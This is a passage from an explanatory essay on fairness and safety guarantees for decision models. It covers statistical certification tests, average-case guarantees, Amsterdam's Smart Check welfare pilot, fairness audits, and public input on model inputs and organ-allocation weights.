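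However, the patient often spent more time with high blood sugar, because the rule didn't cover it. When Thomas and colleagues constrained high blood sugar instead, the program returned "No Solution Found" in every trial, since each of the 27 options either increased high blood sugar or made overall control worse. They say the framework does not deal with undesirable behavior that the user never considered. The rule also compared each option with the doctor's starting ranges, so it would have allowed any harm that those ranges already caused.

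### Populations that change after training

The safety test assumes that future cases come from the same population as the held-out ones. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 1 percent of salaried good payers and 6 percent of self-employed ones. If 20 percent of good payers are self-employed, the overall rate is 2 percent. If that share rises to 90 percent, the rate becomes 5.5 percent, which breaks the managers' 5 percent rule even though the model hasn't changed.

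Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, adapted the test to this problem. Their method requires the modeler to know the future mix of groups, exactly or within limits (*A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, 2022). The model then has to pass the test for every mix the modeler considers possible. If the lender expects the self-employed to make up between 10 and 50 percent of good payers, the worst case is 50 percent, where the refusal rate is 3.5 percent. The held-out sample has to be large enough to show that 3.5 percent is safely below 5 percent, which takes more cases than it would for 2 percent.

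The method handles a change in the size of the groups, but not a change within them. If a recession made the self-employed look riskier on paper, their 6 percent could rise to 15, and the certificate would no longer hold. Real populations can change enough within a few years to affect a model. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022), a model trained on 2014 income data for US states could lose accuracy and show a wider gap between groups when reused on 2018 data.

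### Guarantees that hold on average

Conformal methods offer a weaker guarantee but need far fewer cases. Suppose the lender can lower its threshold for older applicants, which can only reduce the number of good payers it refuses. It takes 50 held-out older borrowers who repaid and sets the threshold at their second-lowest score, so it would have refused one of them. The next older good payer is equally likely to hold any rank among the 51 scores, and the lender refuses that person only if they rank lowest or second-lowest, which has a probability of 2/51, or 3.9 percent.

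The general theorem, which appears in *CARE* (2026), a paper on medical summaries, chooses the least cautious setting for which

(sum of the losses on n cases + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where each loss is between 0 and 1 and α is the tolerated average loss. The added 1 treats the next case as if it were the worst possible. At an observed rate of 2 percent and an α of 5 percent, about 32 cases are enough, compared with 1,665 under Hoeffding's inequality.

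The savings come from a weaker guarantee. The 3.9 percent is an average over all the samples of 50 that the lender might have drawn. In about 28 percent of those samples, the lender would set the threshold too high and refuse more than 5 percent of older good payers. A Seldonian test limits the share of such samples to 5 percent.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither kind of guarantee is strictly better. High-probability bounds protect against the worst outcomes but are more conservative, while average guarantees are tighter but permit some violations. Their method can also make an untested model safer, whereas a Seldonian test can only accept or reject one. It starts with an old policy known to be safe and limits how much more likely a new policy can make any action. Suppose the lender's old policy approves a certain kind of applicant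 10 percent of the time and its new model would approve 60 percent. With a limit of three times the old probability, approval falls to 30 percent and refusal stays at 40, and rescaling these to total 100 gives a 43 percent chance of approval. The method sets the limit using data from the old policy. For a lender, the drawback is that two identical applicants could get different answers by chance.

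The basic theorem requires that moving the setting in one direction never increase the loss. Group constraints can violate this requirement, because lowering a threshold can narrow the gap between two groups and then widen it. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) removes the requirement and applies the result to predictions of reoffending across overlapping race and sex groups. The guarantee is looser when the chosen setting is more sensitive to individual records.

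### A prohibition at 95 percent confidence

Most people who believe a lender must not discriminate don't attach a confidence level, such as 95 percent, to that rule. *AI Safety*, a UMass website by members of the Seldonian group, defends attaching one, arguing that an algorithm that required certainty could never act. Philosophers have debated the same problem for absolute prohibitions, which hold no matter how much good would come from breaking them.

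Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, imagine a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to stop it is to shoot the skier. Nobody can tell whether the skier knows nothing of the danger or is trying to murder the ten. Under an absolute ban on intentionally killing the innocent, shooting is wrong in the first case but may be right in the second.

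An absolutist could say that any chance of innocence rules out shooting. By that standard no court could punish anyone, because some chance of innocence always remains. One could instead multiply the probability of innocence by a very large but finite weight, but then the ban works like a penalty and is no longer absolute.

The remaining option is a threshold, under which shooting is wrong only if the chance of innocence exceeds, say, 5 percent. A tolerated failure probability of 5 percent works in much the same way. This creates a problem when two skiers each threaten a different ten people and each has a 4 percent chance of being innocent. Considered separately, each shooting is permissible, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 7.8 percent, so shooting both is wrong.

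One reply is to judge whole plans instead of single acts, which would forbid shooting both skiers. But whether someone may shoot the second skier would then depend on whether they had already shot the first, and it's hard to see why that should matter to the second skier or to the ten people below. Another reply is to accept that permission to shoot each skier doesn't imply permission to shoot both. On this view a prohibition protects each person separately, and adding up risks to different people is the kind of reasoning absolutists reject. This seems the better reply for anyone who bases side constraints, as Nozick does, on the separateness of persons.

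A lender could also prohibit itself from using any model that has not passed the test. It can obey that rule with certainty, since it controls whether it runs the test. But the rule only requires the lender to take care, and an older applicant whom a certified model wrongly refuses may not think that is enough. Giving up models would not remove the risk either, because the lender's staff also refuse people wrongly, perhaps more often, and at a rate nobody has measured.

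### Twenty models with a 5 percent risk each

Suppose a regulator oversees 20 lenders, each with a certified model that has a 5 percent chance of breaking the rule. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one model breaks it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With 100 lenders it is over 99 percent. Each lender can defend its decision to use its model, but the regulator can be almost sure that some model is breaking the rule, without knowing which.

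The regulator could require a stricter test. If each of the 20 models has a failure probability of at most 0.25 percent, the chance of any failure is at most 5 percent, whether or not the failures are independent. At an observed rate of 2 percent, Hoeffding's inequality then requires 3,329 cases per lender, twice as many as before. With 1,000 lenders, each would need 5,502. Because the required number of cases grows slowly with the number of lenders, large lenders can meet the stricter rule, but a small one may never have thousands of older borrowers who repaid.

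Whether the regulator should demand this depends on who bears the risk. If each applicant deals with one lender, the other 19 models add nothing to that person's risk, and the reply based on separate persons has some force. The reply is much weaker for someone whom 20 models score for loans, insurance, jobs and housing, because that person alone bears the 64 percent risk.

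## From a constrained model to a decision

A test or proof certifies a model, but a lender's decisions also depend on its database, thresholds and staff. The lender's managers could make three claims about their rule on late payments. The first is that the model never gives a higher score to someone who is further behind. The second is that the lender as a whole never favors an applicant whose records show more missed payments. The third and most ambitious is that nobody benefits from actually missing more payments. A proof about the model's formula establishes only the first claim.

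### Between the formula and the applicant

The constrained scores in the lender's table were 0.90 for borrowers who are up to date, 0.70 for those one month behind and 0.52 for those two or more months behind. If the lender uses one threshold for everyone, its decisions follow the rule too, because nobody can reach the threshold by falling further behind. But the lender might send applicants who are three or more months behind to a hardship team, which lends to anyone scoring above 0.50, while other staff require 0.55. An applicant three months behind would then get a loan, and an applicant two months behind would not. These decisions break the rule, even though each department's policy is reasonable and the model still satisfies its constraint.

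A group constraint can fail when the threshold changes, even if the same threshold applies to everyone. Suppose 50 of 100 older applicants and 50 of 100 younger ones score 0.80. Another 10 older applicants and 40 younger ones score 0.60, and the rest score 0.40. At a threshold of 0.66, the lender approves half of each group. If it raises its interest rate and the threshold drops to 0.55, it approves 60 percent of older applicants and 90 percent of younger ones.

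Retraining can also undo a constraint. If next year's modeler omits the rule about months behind from the training code, the odd scores of 0.50 and 0.60 may come back. Even if the modeler keeps it, a new input that rises with months behind can cancel the rule's effect, as the count of calls from collections staff did in the earlier example.

The records may be wrong. If the lender's data supplier reports missed card payments but not missed rent, someone three months behind on rent has a recorded count of zero and scores 0.90, while someone one month behind on a credit card scores 0.70. The person who is further behind gets the higher score, even though every decision follows the rule as far as the database shows.

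A flawed label can make a rule that refers to the label, such as equal opportunity, ineffective, but it does not affect the direction rule, which holds whatever the model learned to predict. Suppose 100 older and 100 younger applicants would all repay in full, but the label counts only repayment within two years, and 20 of the older applicants would take 30 months. The lender approves 90 of the younger applicants and 72 of the 80 older ones whom the label counts as good, so it satisfies equal opportunity at 90 percent for each group. If it approves only five of the 20 slower payers, it has approved 77 percent of the older people who would repay.

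The applicants may also differ from the people in the records. A lender learns outcomes only for people it lent to, just as a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if it releases them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss this "selective label" problem in *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores. If judges jail people partly for reasons missing from the records, the behavior of released defendants is a poor guide to how jailed ones would have behaved.

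### What the modeler must hand over

Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that fairness is a property of the whole decision system, since a prediction affects people only when someone acts on it. But a decision-maker who wants fair decisions depends on information that only the modeler has. Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that once the decision-maker imposes a group constraint, a single conversion from scores to probabilities is no longer enough, and the modeler must supply two pieces of information for each protected group.

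One item is the group's calibration function, which converts a score into a probability of repayment. If a score of 0.70 means a 70 percent chance of repayment for younger applicants and an 80 percent chance for older ones, a lender that reads it the same way for everyone will refuse some older applicants it should accept. The other is the distribution of probabilities in each group. With it, the managers could have seen that 40 younger applicants and 10 older ones were just below the old threshold. They could also have worked out which pairs of thresholds, one for each group, satisfy the constraint, and chosen the most profitable pair.

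The most profitable rule can refuse the applicants most likely to repay. Suppose the managers require that exactly 80 percent of approved applicants repay in every group. In one group of 100, 80 people have a 95 percent chance of repaying and 20 have a 50 percent chance, so approving everyone gives an expected repayment rate of 86 percent. The lender can bring this down to 80 percent by refusing 40 of the people with a 95 percent chance. Scantamburlo and colleagues report a general result: when the required rate is below a group's overall repayment rate, the optimal rule approves the people with the lowest probabilities of repaying. If missed payments lower that probability, an applicant could lose a loan by paying on time, even though the model satisfies the direction rule.

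The modeler can build a group constraint into training instead, which leaves less work for the decision-maker. But the decision-maker must then fix the decision rule in advance and cannot safely change it later. Scantamburlo and colleagues think fixing the rule in advance is often unrealistic. A lender that changes its interest rates several times a year, for example, would have to keep retraining the model.

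### When staff overrule the score

Suppose a model approves 50 of the 100 applicants in each of two groups, and loan officers may reverse its refusals. If they reverse 10 refusals in one group and two in the other, the final approval rates are 60 and 52 percent, even though the model's rates were equal.

Officials often overrule scores, and not at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia and found that a convict's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. The departures linked to race gave Black convicts longer sentences. The advice also had less effect over time, which counts against the common fear that officials come to follow a machine without thinking.

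The first randomized field trial of risk scores in court covered 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, which rates the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. When the judge saw the score, the decision matched its recommendation 70 percent of the time. The rates of wrongly lenient and wrongly harsh decisions did not differ significantly between cases with and without the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this as strong evidence that such tools have little effect. But Grimon and Mills, who ran a larger trial in another field, point out that only one judge took part, so the trial is weak evidence about judges in general. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) adds that researchers usually treat a judge's willingness to follow a score as a fixed trait, though the design of the experiment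 can change it.

The trial result falls far short of the gains estimated in simulations. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated that following a machine learning model in bail decisions could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent, or jailing by up to 41.9 percent. Part of the difference may come from overrides, and part from the Public Safety Assessment being much simpler than their model. The evidence so far is not enough to separate the two.

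Overrides can also improve decisions. Angelova and colleagues (2025) studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm by overruling it. The better judges were less likely to release defendants charged with violence against an adult. The worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is not a strong predictor of misconduct.

The most encouraging trial, described in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), took place in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Each child had a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's past contact with the agency and did not use the new allegation. The experiment randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household,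 to have their scores either available to the team or hidden. Teams looked at the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could.

Children in the group with visible scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have used the score as a summary of family history, which left them more time to think about the current allegation. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the score would have done alone. The evidence is promising but not conclusive. The main measure, an index of harm built from hospital records, improved by 0.05 standard deviations with a p-value of 0.046, and the researchers had specified its components in advance but not the index itself.

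If a lender banned overrides to protect its constraint, it would lose this kind of benefit and could no longer help the applicant whose employer's payroll system had failed. It could instead allow overrides based on facts that the model lacks and forbid those that only change how much lateness counts. Since nobody can query a loan officer the way they can query a model, the lender would also have to log each override with its reason and compare override rates across groups.

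### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department tried harder than most organizations to build a fair model, and it disclosed enough for outsiders to trace what went wrong. The fullest account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, the newspaper *Trouw* and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. When someone applies for benefits, a caseworker can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over this screening, hoping to run fewer investigations and find more real errors. It had reason to be careful, because a national system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud had contributed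 to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city excluded gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postal codes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The training label was "investigation-worthy", which the city admitted its staff interpreted subjectively, according to Lighthouse Reports.

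The city also adopted a group constraint. Because a wrongful investigation does harm, it wanted the model to wrongly flag an equal share of every group. Lighthouse's figures for the first version show how much depended on that choice:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
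| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the last measure but non-Dutch applicants by the city's own measure, although it had never been given anyone's nationality. It wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14 percent more often than women. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which few organizations do, and found that they were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

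To correct the model, the city reweighted the training records. Among past cases that had merited investigation, it gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. The gap by nationality almost disappeared. But the city corrected only for nationality, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which it had not checked, widened. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) found in simulations that reweighting could similarly move errors onto smaller groups with more true cases. It adds that reweighting may repair harm when the labels undercount a group's cases, so the effect depends on what is wrong with the records.

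In internal tests, the corrected model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot ended, the city wrote in the *Researchworthiness* entry of the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry also describes the human safeguards, under which one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would make the decision.

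The city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model in 2023. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding the applications that merited investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others, reversing the disparities in the first version.

A change of population explains at least the excess of flags. Caseworkers had already picked out the training cases as suspicious, and more than half of them merited investigation. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. If 7 percent is also the share that merits investigation, and the inputs are equally informative in both populations, the odds behind every score are about 13 times too high. A score of 0.56 then means a roughly 9 percent chance that a case merits investigation. Lighthouse thinks a higher threshold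 would easily have fixed the excess of flags. It might not have fixed the gaps between groups, since moving a threshold can widen or narrow them.

Those gaps are harder to explain, and some of the reversal may be chance. If the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of applicants, about the same as the first version, and half the applicants were women, a 22 percent difference means it wrongly flagged about 132 women and 108 men. Two groups with the same true rate would differ by at least that much about one time in ten. The pilot of 1,600 people was too small to show that the model was fair, and it may have been too small to show that the model was unfair.

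Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. The team wanted about 12 more months of testing. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said a pilot that showed enormous bias would have been very hard to justify. The city estimates it spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte.

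People involved drew different lessons. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser who had worked on the project, said the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had informally advised the city, thought the idea was wrong from the start. He had warned that equalizing errors by nationality would not protect people with a combination of traits, such as migrant women. He suggested the city build a model to find people who are entitled to benefits but have not applied. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and their advocates, had called for an end to the project because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

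Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that stopping was also a decision, because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The point is fair, so the city still owes welfare applicants a remedy. But it is a weak argument for Smart Check, because the pilot found no gain in accuracy that would justify replacing one set of errors with another.

### What an audit can establish

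Outsiders learned this much because Amsterdam cooperated. European data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement Lighthouse knows of. The arrangement required trust, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

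An uncooperative company can pass an audit and then change its model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much room this leaves. They imagine an auditor who records the model's decisions on B people. Afterwards the company may deploy any model that gives those B people the same answers. However well the auditor chooses them, the company can widen the gap in approval rates by at least

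(N − B) / s,

where s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of people refused in the favored group plus the number approved in the other.

The lender in the section on group constraints approved 800 of 1,000 people in group A and 400 of 1,000 in group B. N is the 200 people rejected in group A plus the 400 approved in group B, or 600. After an audit of 100 people, the lender could widen the gap by 50 points, from 40 to 90. After an audit of 500, it could still widen the gap by 10 points. These figures are the worst case, which assumes that the company wants to discriminate and that its model is flexible enough to memorize the audited answers. When Verma and colleagues tested this manipulation with ordinary models on three datasets, the gap grew by less than the formula's maximum, but larger audits never removed the problem. An auditor with more access could record a digital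 fingerprint of the approved model and later check that the company still uses it, which would detect a replaced model but not a changed threshold.

Freezing the model is too strict for a lender with legitimate reasons to update it. In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) propose that the lender tell the auditor which family of models it might switch to. The auditor then estimates the current gap in approval rates and identifies models in the family with the same gap, which the lender may adopt. They prove that this is possible for any finite list of models, but not for every infinitely flexible family. The guarantee covers only the size of the gap, so a replacement could refuse entirely different people or break a direction rule that the old model obeyed.

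An auditor who can only submit applications and read the answers can still detect large violations with few queries. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) presents a test that submits one case at a time and stops once the evidence is strong enough either way. The regulator sets a tolerance, such as a gap of five points in approval rates. If a lender approves 80 percent of one group and 40 percent of another, about 30 cases from each group put the gap three standard errors above that tolerance. If the rates were 50 and 43 percent, reaching the same threshold would take about 11,000 cases from each. Pitsiorlas and colleagues likewise found that audits of models near the tolerance often ended without a verdict. Equal opportunity was harder to audit than statistical parity because it compares only people with a good label.

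A direction rule is easier to disprove, because one pair of applications that violates it is enough. Finding no violations in the pairs tested doesn't prove that the rule always holds, but an auditor who can read the formula may be able to verify that directly.

None of these tests covers what staff do with the score, or whether the records are right. To check either, an auditor needs data on what happened to real people, and often lacks data on their protected traits. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) tried a method that works without data on protected traits on a simple rule-based system. The Dutch student finance agency used the system from 2012 to 2023 to check for misuse of college grants, and it contributed to indirect discrimination. A program searched for clusters of students whom the system treated differently from the rest, without using their migration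 background. The cluster with the largest difference had more students in vocational education, more who lived near their parents, and more aged 15 to 18 or 25 to 50. An auditor can use such a result to decide where to look, but the researchers still had to compare it with an analysis that used data on migration background to learn whether the cluster matched a disadvantaged group.

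## Asking people which constraints to impose

An auditor can check a model only against rules that somebody has already chosen. In Amsterdam, the city chose the rules and ran its pilot despite the Participation Council's objections. A decision-maker who wants other people's views can ask them which inputs a model should be allowed to use, show them what each possible rule would do, or let them write the rules.

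### Asking whether an input is fair

Judges in Broward County, Florida, have used COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk that a defendant will offend again. In 2016 Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *The Case for Process Fairness in Learning*, reported a survey about nine inputs that could predict reoffending there. They recruited 100 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. For each input, the workers said whether it was fair to use it, whether it was fair if it made the estimate more accurate, and whether it was fair if it made Black people more likely than white people to get a high risk rating. These are the percentages who answered "fair":

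| Input | At first sight | If it raises accuracy | If it raises disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prior offenses | 95 | 93 | 83 |
| Description of the current charge | 86 | 92 | 71 |
| Juvenile felonies | 74 | 80 | 61 |
| Juvenile misdemeanors | 65 | 71 | 53 |
| Age | 44 | 61 | 32 |
| Sex | 26 | 55 | 24 |
| Race | 21 | 42 | 17 |

Most workers rejected age and sex as inputs at first, accepted both if they improved accuracy, and rejected both if they widened the racial gap. In real records, the same input can both improve accuracy and widen the gap, but nobody asked the workers about that case. They also didn't know how large the gain in accuracy would be. Someone who would accept the use of race for a ten-point gain might refuse it for half a point.

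Grgić-Hlača and colleagues turn the answers into a measure for a whole model. The fairness of a set of inputs S is the share of people who accept all of them:

fairness(S) = people who accept every input in S / people asked.

They calculate it in three ways. Feature-apriori fairness uses the first answer for every input. Feature-accuracy fairness uses the second answer for inputs that improve accuracy and the first answer for the rest. Feature-disparity fairness uses the third answer for inputs that widen the gap in errors between groups and the first answer for the rest.

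Counting the people who accept the whole set of inputs matters because separate votes on each input can mislead. Suppose 99 people judge three inputs, and 33 object only to income, 33 only to credit history and 33 only to age. Each input wins its vote by two to one, but nobody accepts a model that uses all three.

In 2018 Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, in *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, made this measure a hard constraint. The modeler picks t, the largest share of people whom the model may overrule, and then solves

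maximize accuracy(S) subject to 1 − fairness(S) ≤ t

over every possible set of inputs. Nine inputs make 512 sets, so a computer can train a model on each one and keep the most accurate that qualifies. A second dataset, on police stops in New York, had 30 inputs and therefore more than a billion sets. For that they used a faster approximate search, which came close to the best answer wherever they could check it.

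At t = 0, the only admissible model in practice uses no inputs and makes the same prediction for everyone. In the 2016 study, that model was right 56 percent of the time. A model that used only prior offenses was right 63 percent of the time, and 95 of the 100 workers accepted it. The most accurate of the 512 models, which used race, sex and age, was right 68 percent of the time, but only 12 workers accepted all its inputs.

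Loosening the limit slightly can also change the model a great deal. In the 2018 search, raising t at first added the current charge and juvenile felonies to prior offenses. At about t = 0.55, training replaced those two additions with age. Objections to age probably used up almost the whole allowance, leaving no room for people who accepted age but objected to another feature.

This procedure produces a list of banned inputs, and dropping race can shift extra weight onto prior offenses, an effect the workers never considered. Wang and colleagues object more generally that the measure covers only which inputs a model uses, not how it uses them. For example, a model that rated people as safer for having more convictions would still score 95 percent.

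### Why people disagree about inputs

Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) looked into the reasons behind such answers in a larger survey, *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They asked 576 Americans about ten inputs from the COMPAS questionnaire. The respondents were 196 Mechanical Turk workers and 380 people whom a survey firm chose to resemble the census population. Among the workers, 95 percent thought it fair to use a defendant's current charge, and 21 percent thought it fair to use their education and behavior at school. The workers split 46 to 44 percent on personality. Most of them called five of the ten inputs unfair, even though the ten did not include race or sex.

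Respondents also rated each input on eight properties, including whether it was relevant, reliable or private, whether the defendant could choose to change it, and whether it caused people to break bail. A simple model trained on these ratings correctly predicted 88 percent of the time whether a respondent would call an input fair. Because one model worked for most people, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues conclude that people judge fairness from these properties in similar ways, and disagree mainly about which properties an input has.

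Guessing the majority's answer for each input would have been right about 72 percent of the time, and using the ratings removed more than half of the remaining mistakes, which is impressive. The conclusion is less secure, because relevance had by far the strongest effect, and calling an input "relevant for making this decision" is already close to a moral judgment. Someone who thinks it unfair to hold school grades against a defendant may call the grades irrelevant for that reason, and better data on grades and crime would not change their mind.

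Few of the people who answered these surveys were likely to face a COMPAS score. The 2016 sample had 16 non-white workers, three of them Black, while 51 percent of the defendants in the records were Black. Of the non-white workers, 63 percent thought it fair to use prior offenses if that raised Black defendants' risk ratings, compared with 87 percent of white workers. Sixteen people are too few to establish a difference, but the pooled figure of 83 percent would not show one if it existed.

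The choice of sample matters in other ways too. In the first 2018 study, very conservative workers rated inputs as fairer than very liberal workers did. In the second, the odds that someone from the census-like sample called an input fair were about 1.5 times those for a Mechanical Turk worker who rated its properties the same way. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues say they do not claim that Mechanical Turk workers are the right people to ask.

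### Showing people what each option would do

Surveys of this kind ask people to judge before anyone has seen a result. US transplant officials have tried asking afterward. OPTN, which sets the rules for US transplants, used to sort candidates into ranked classes, so someone just outside a boundary could fall behind everyone inside it. In December 2018 its board approved a framework called continuous distribution for all organs, according to OPTN's *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata*. It gives each candidate a single score combining factors such as medical urgency, expected survival after the transplant and how easily the organ can reach them.

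The committees that draft the policy set a rating scale and a weight for each factor. OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Committee Update* (2023) defines the rating scale as how much preference a candidate gets within a factor, and the weight as how much that factor counts toward the total. (Here a weight is a coefficient, not an omission weight.) Healio's *Continuous kidney allocation may be the future alternative* (2021) gives the proposed kidney score as a weighted sum of this kind.

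Suppose two candidates for an organ are rated on urgency and expected survival. The first rates 0.8 for urgency and 0.5 for survival, and the second rates 0.4 and 0.8. If urgency has a weight of 0.4 and survival 0.6, their scores are 0.62 and 0.64, and the second candidate gets the organ. If the weights are swapped, the scores are 0.68 and 0.56, and the first candidate gets it. Few people could say in the abstract whether urgency should have a weight of 0.4 or 0.6, but they may have firmer views about how many deaths on the waiting list are acceptable.

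Simulating a national policy takes time, so a committee can examine only a few options in each round. OPTN's *Second Round of Simulated Modeling Results for Continuous Distribution* describes a first round that tested extreme scenarios and a second that refined them. In *Ethics-by-design*, Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues (2022) built a tool that uses machine learning to estimate the effects of a new set of weights, and optimization to search for weights that reach a stated target.

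Suppose simulations gave these invented results:

| Weight on urgency | Deaths on the waiting list | Deaths within a year of a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 260 | 100 |
| 0.4 | 210 | 110 |
| 0.6 | 180 | 135 |
| 0.8 | 170 | 180 |

A committee could ask for the fewest deaths on the waiting list with no more than 120 deaths after transplants. Interpolating between the table's rows gives a weight of about 0.48, with 198 deaths on the list. Each additional death after a transplant comes with five fewer on the waiting list between weights of 0.2 and 0.4, 1.2 fewer between 0.4 and 0.6, and only about 0.2 fewer between 0.6 and 0.8. This rate is the shadow price of the committee's limit, measured in lives, and people without technical training can debate it.

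Papalexopoulos and colleagues designed the tool for that purpose, so that everyone with a stake could form judgments from the relevant trade-offs. It handles answers that change with information better than the input surveys do, because people see the sizes of the effects before they answer. But they see only the outcomes that someone chose to simulate. A table of deaths omits the years a patient spends on dialysis and the sick people who never reached the waiting list. Simulations also depend on an assumption about how often surgeons will turn down an organ, and a new policy could change that rate. One commenter on OPTN's 2023 update, Catherine Kling, feared that under broader sharing kidneys would travel farther and more of them would start working late or go to waste.

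The underlying predictions contain value choices too. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, reviewed 127 articles on American organ allocation and found that the current risk scores emphasize model performance. A committee that compares policies by predicted deaths inherits any errors in those scores.

Lungs moved to continuous distribution in March 2023. The researchers worked closely with the people who ran the system, and staff of the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the contractor that operates the network, co-wrote *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues). Kidneys have taken much longer. Between January and March 2025, OPTN's kidney committee was still collecting public comments on its *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), which has an appendix of modeling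 goals and "recently optimized weights". In September 2025, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues were still writing about how to design the policy, in *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*. Okada's *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation*, dated September 2026, describes American allocation as distance-based sharing, so the composite score seems not to have reached kidneys yet.

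The argument can reopen even after a plan is drafted. One person commented that the 2025 kidney update closely resembled LYFT, an allocation model that the transplant community had rejected years earlier, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025). The tool can show that critic the consequences of new weights, but the critic may still reject the aim. The committees still choose the factors and the targets. OPTN's ethics committee offers them guidance in *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* but prescribes no specific policy. In January 2026 UNOS was still running allocation, while the federal government was trying to make the network less dependent on it (*UNOS continues to run the deceased-donor organ allocation system* (2026)).

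### Letting people write the rules

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2026), in *I think this is fair*, gave people without AI training the job that experts usually do. They recruited 30 people in Glasgow, from ten nationalities and 11 fields of work. Nineteen were in their twenties, 29 had at least a bachelor's degree, and 14 had applied for a loan before. Each spent almost two hours with a researcher and a program that displayed a credit model with 20 inputs, which the researchers had trained on data from 1,000 German borrowers.

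Participants chose and ranked the inputs on which the model should not discriminate. For each input, they then picked or made up a fairness rule and set the largest violation they would tolerate, from 0 to 100 percent. Finally, they could revise their ranking.

The analysis covers 26 people, who chose about six inputs each. Gender and foreign-worker status came up 21 times each and age 20 times, but 15 people also chose whether the applicant had a registered telephone. Every input except the size of the loan got at least one vote. The 26 participants made 128 pairs of an input and a rule:

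| Rule | What it requires | Times chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing this input alone leaves the decision unchanged | 31 |
| Custom | The participant's own rule, usually two others combined | 28 |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 20 |
| Conditional statistical parity | Equal approval rates among people alike in some relevant way | 18 |
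| Consistency | Similar applicants get similar decisions | 18 |
| Equalized odds | Equal approval rates among good payers, and among bad payers | 10 |
| Statistical parity | Equal approval rates | 0 |

Twenty of the 26 participants used different rules for different inputs. The participants disagreed most about how much unfairness to accept. Among those who made up their own rules, the tolerance ranged from 0.5 percent for a rule about gender to 40 percent for one about the purpose of the loan. Average tolerances for the standard rules were low. For example, people who chose equalized odds for foreign workers would accept a violation of 3.2 percent on average, while experts often allow 10 or 20 percent.

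A limit that strict would be hard to test on these records. The foreign-worker input divides the 1,000 borrowers into groups of 963 and 37. The program displayed results for only 200 people, so the smaller group would have had about seven members. A lender that adopted the participants' limit would need far more records to check whether it had met that limit.

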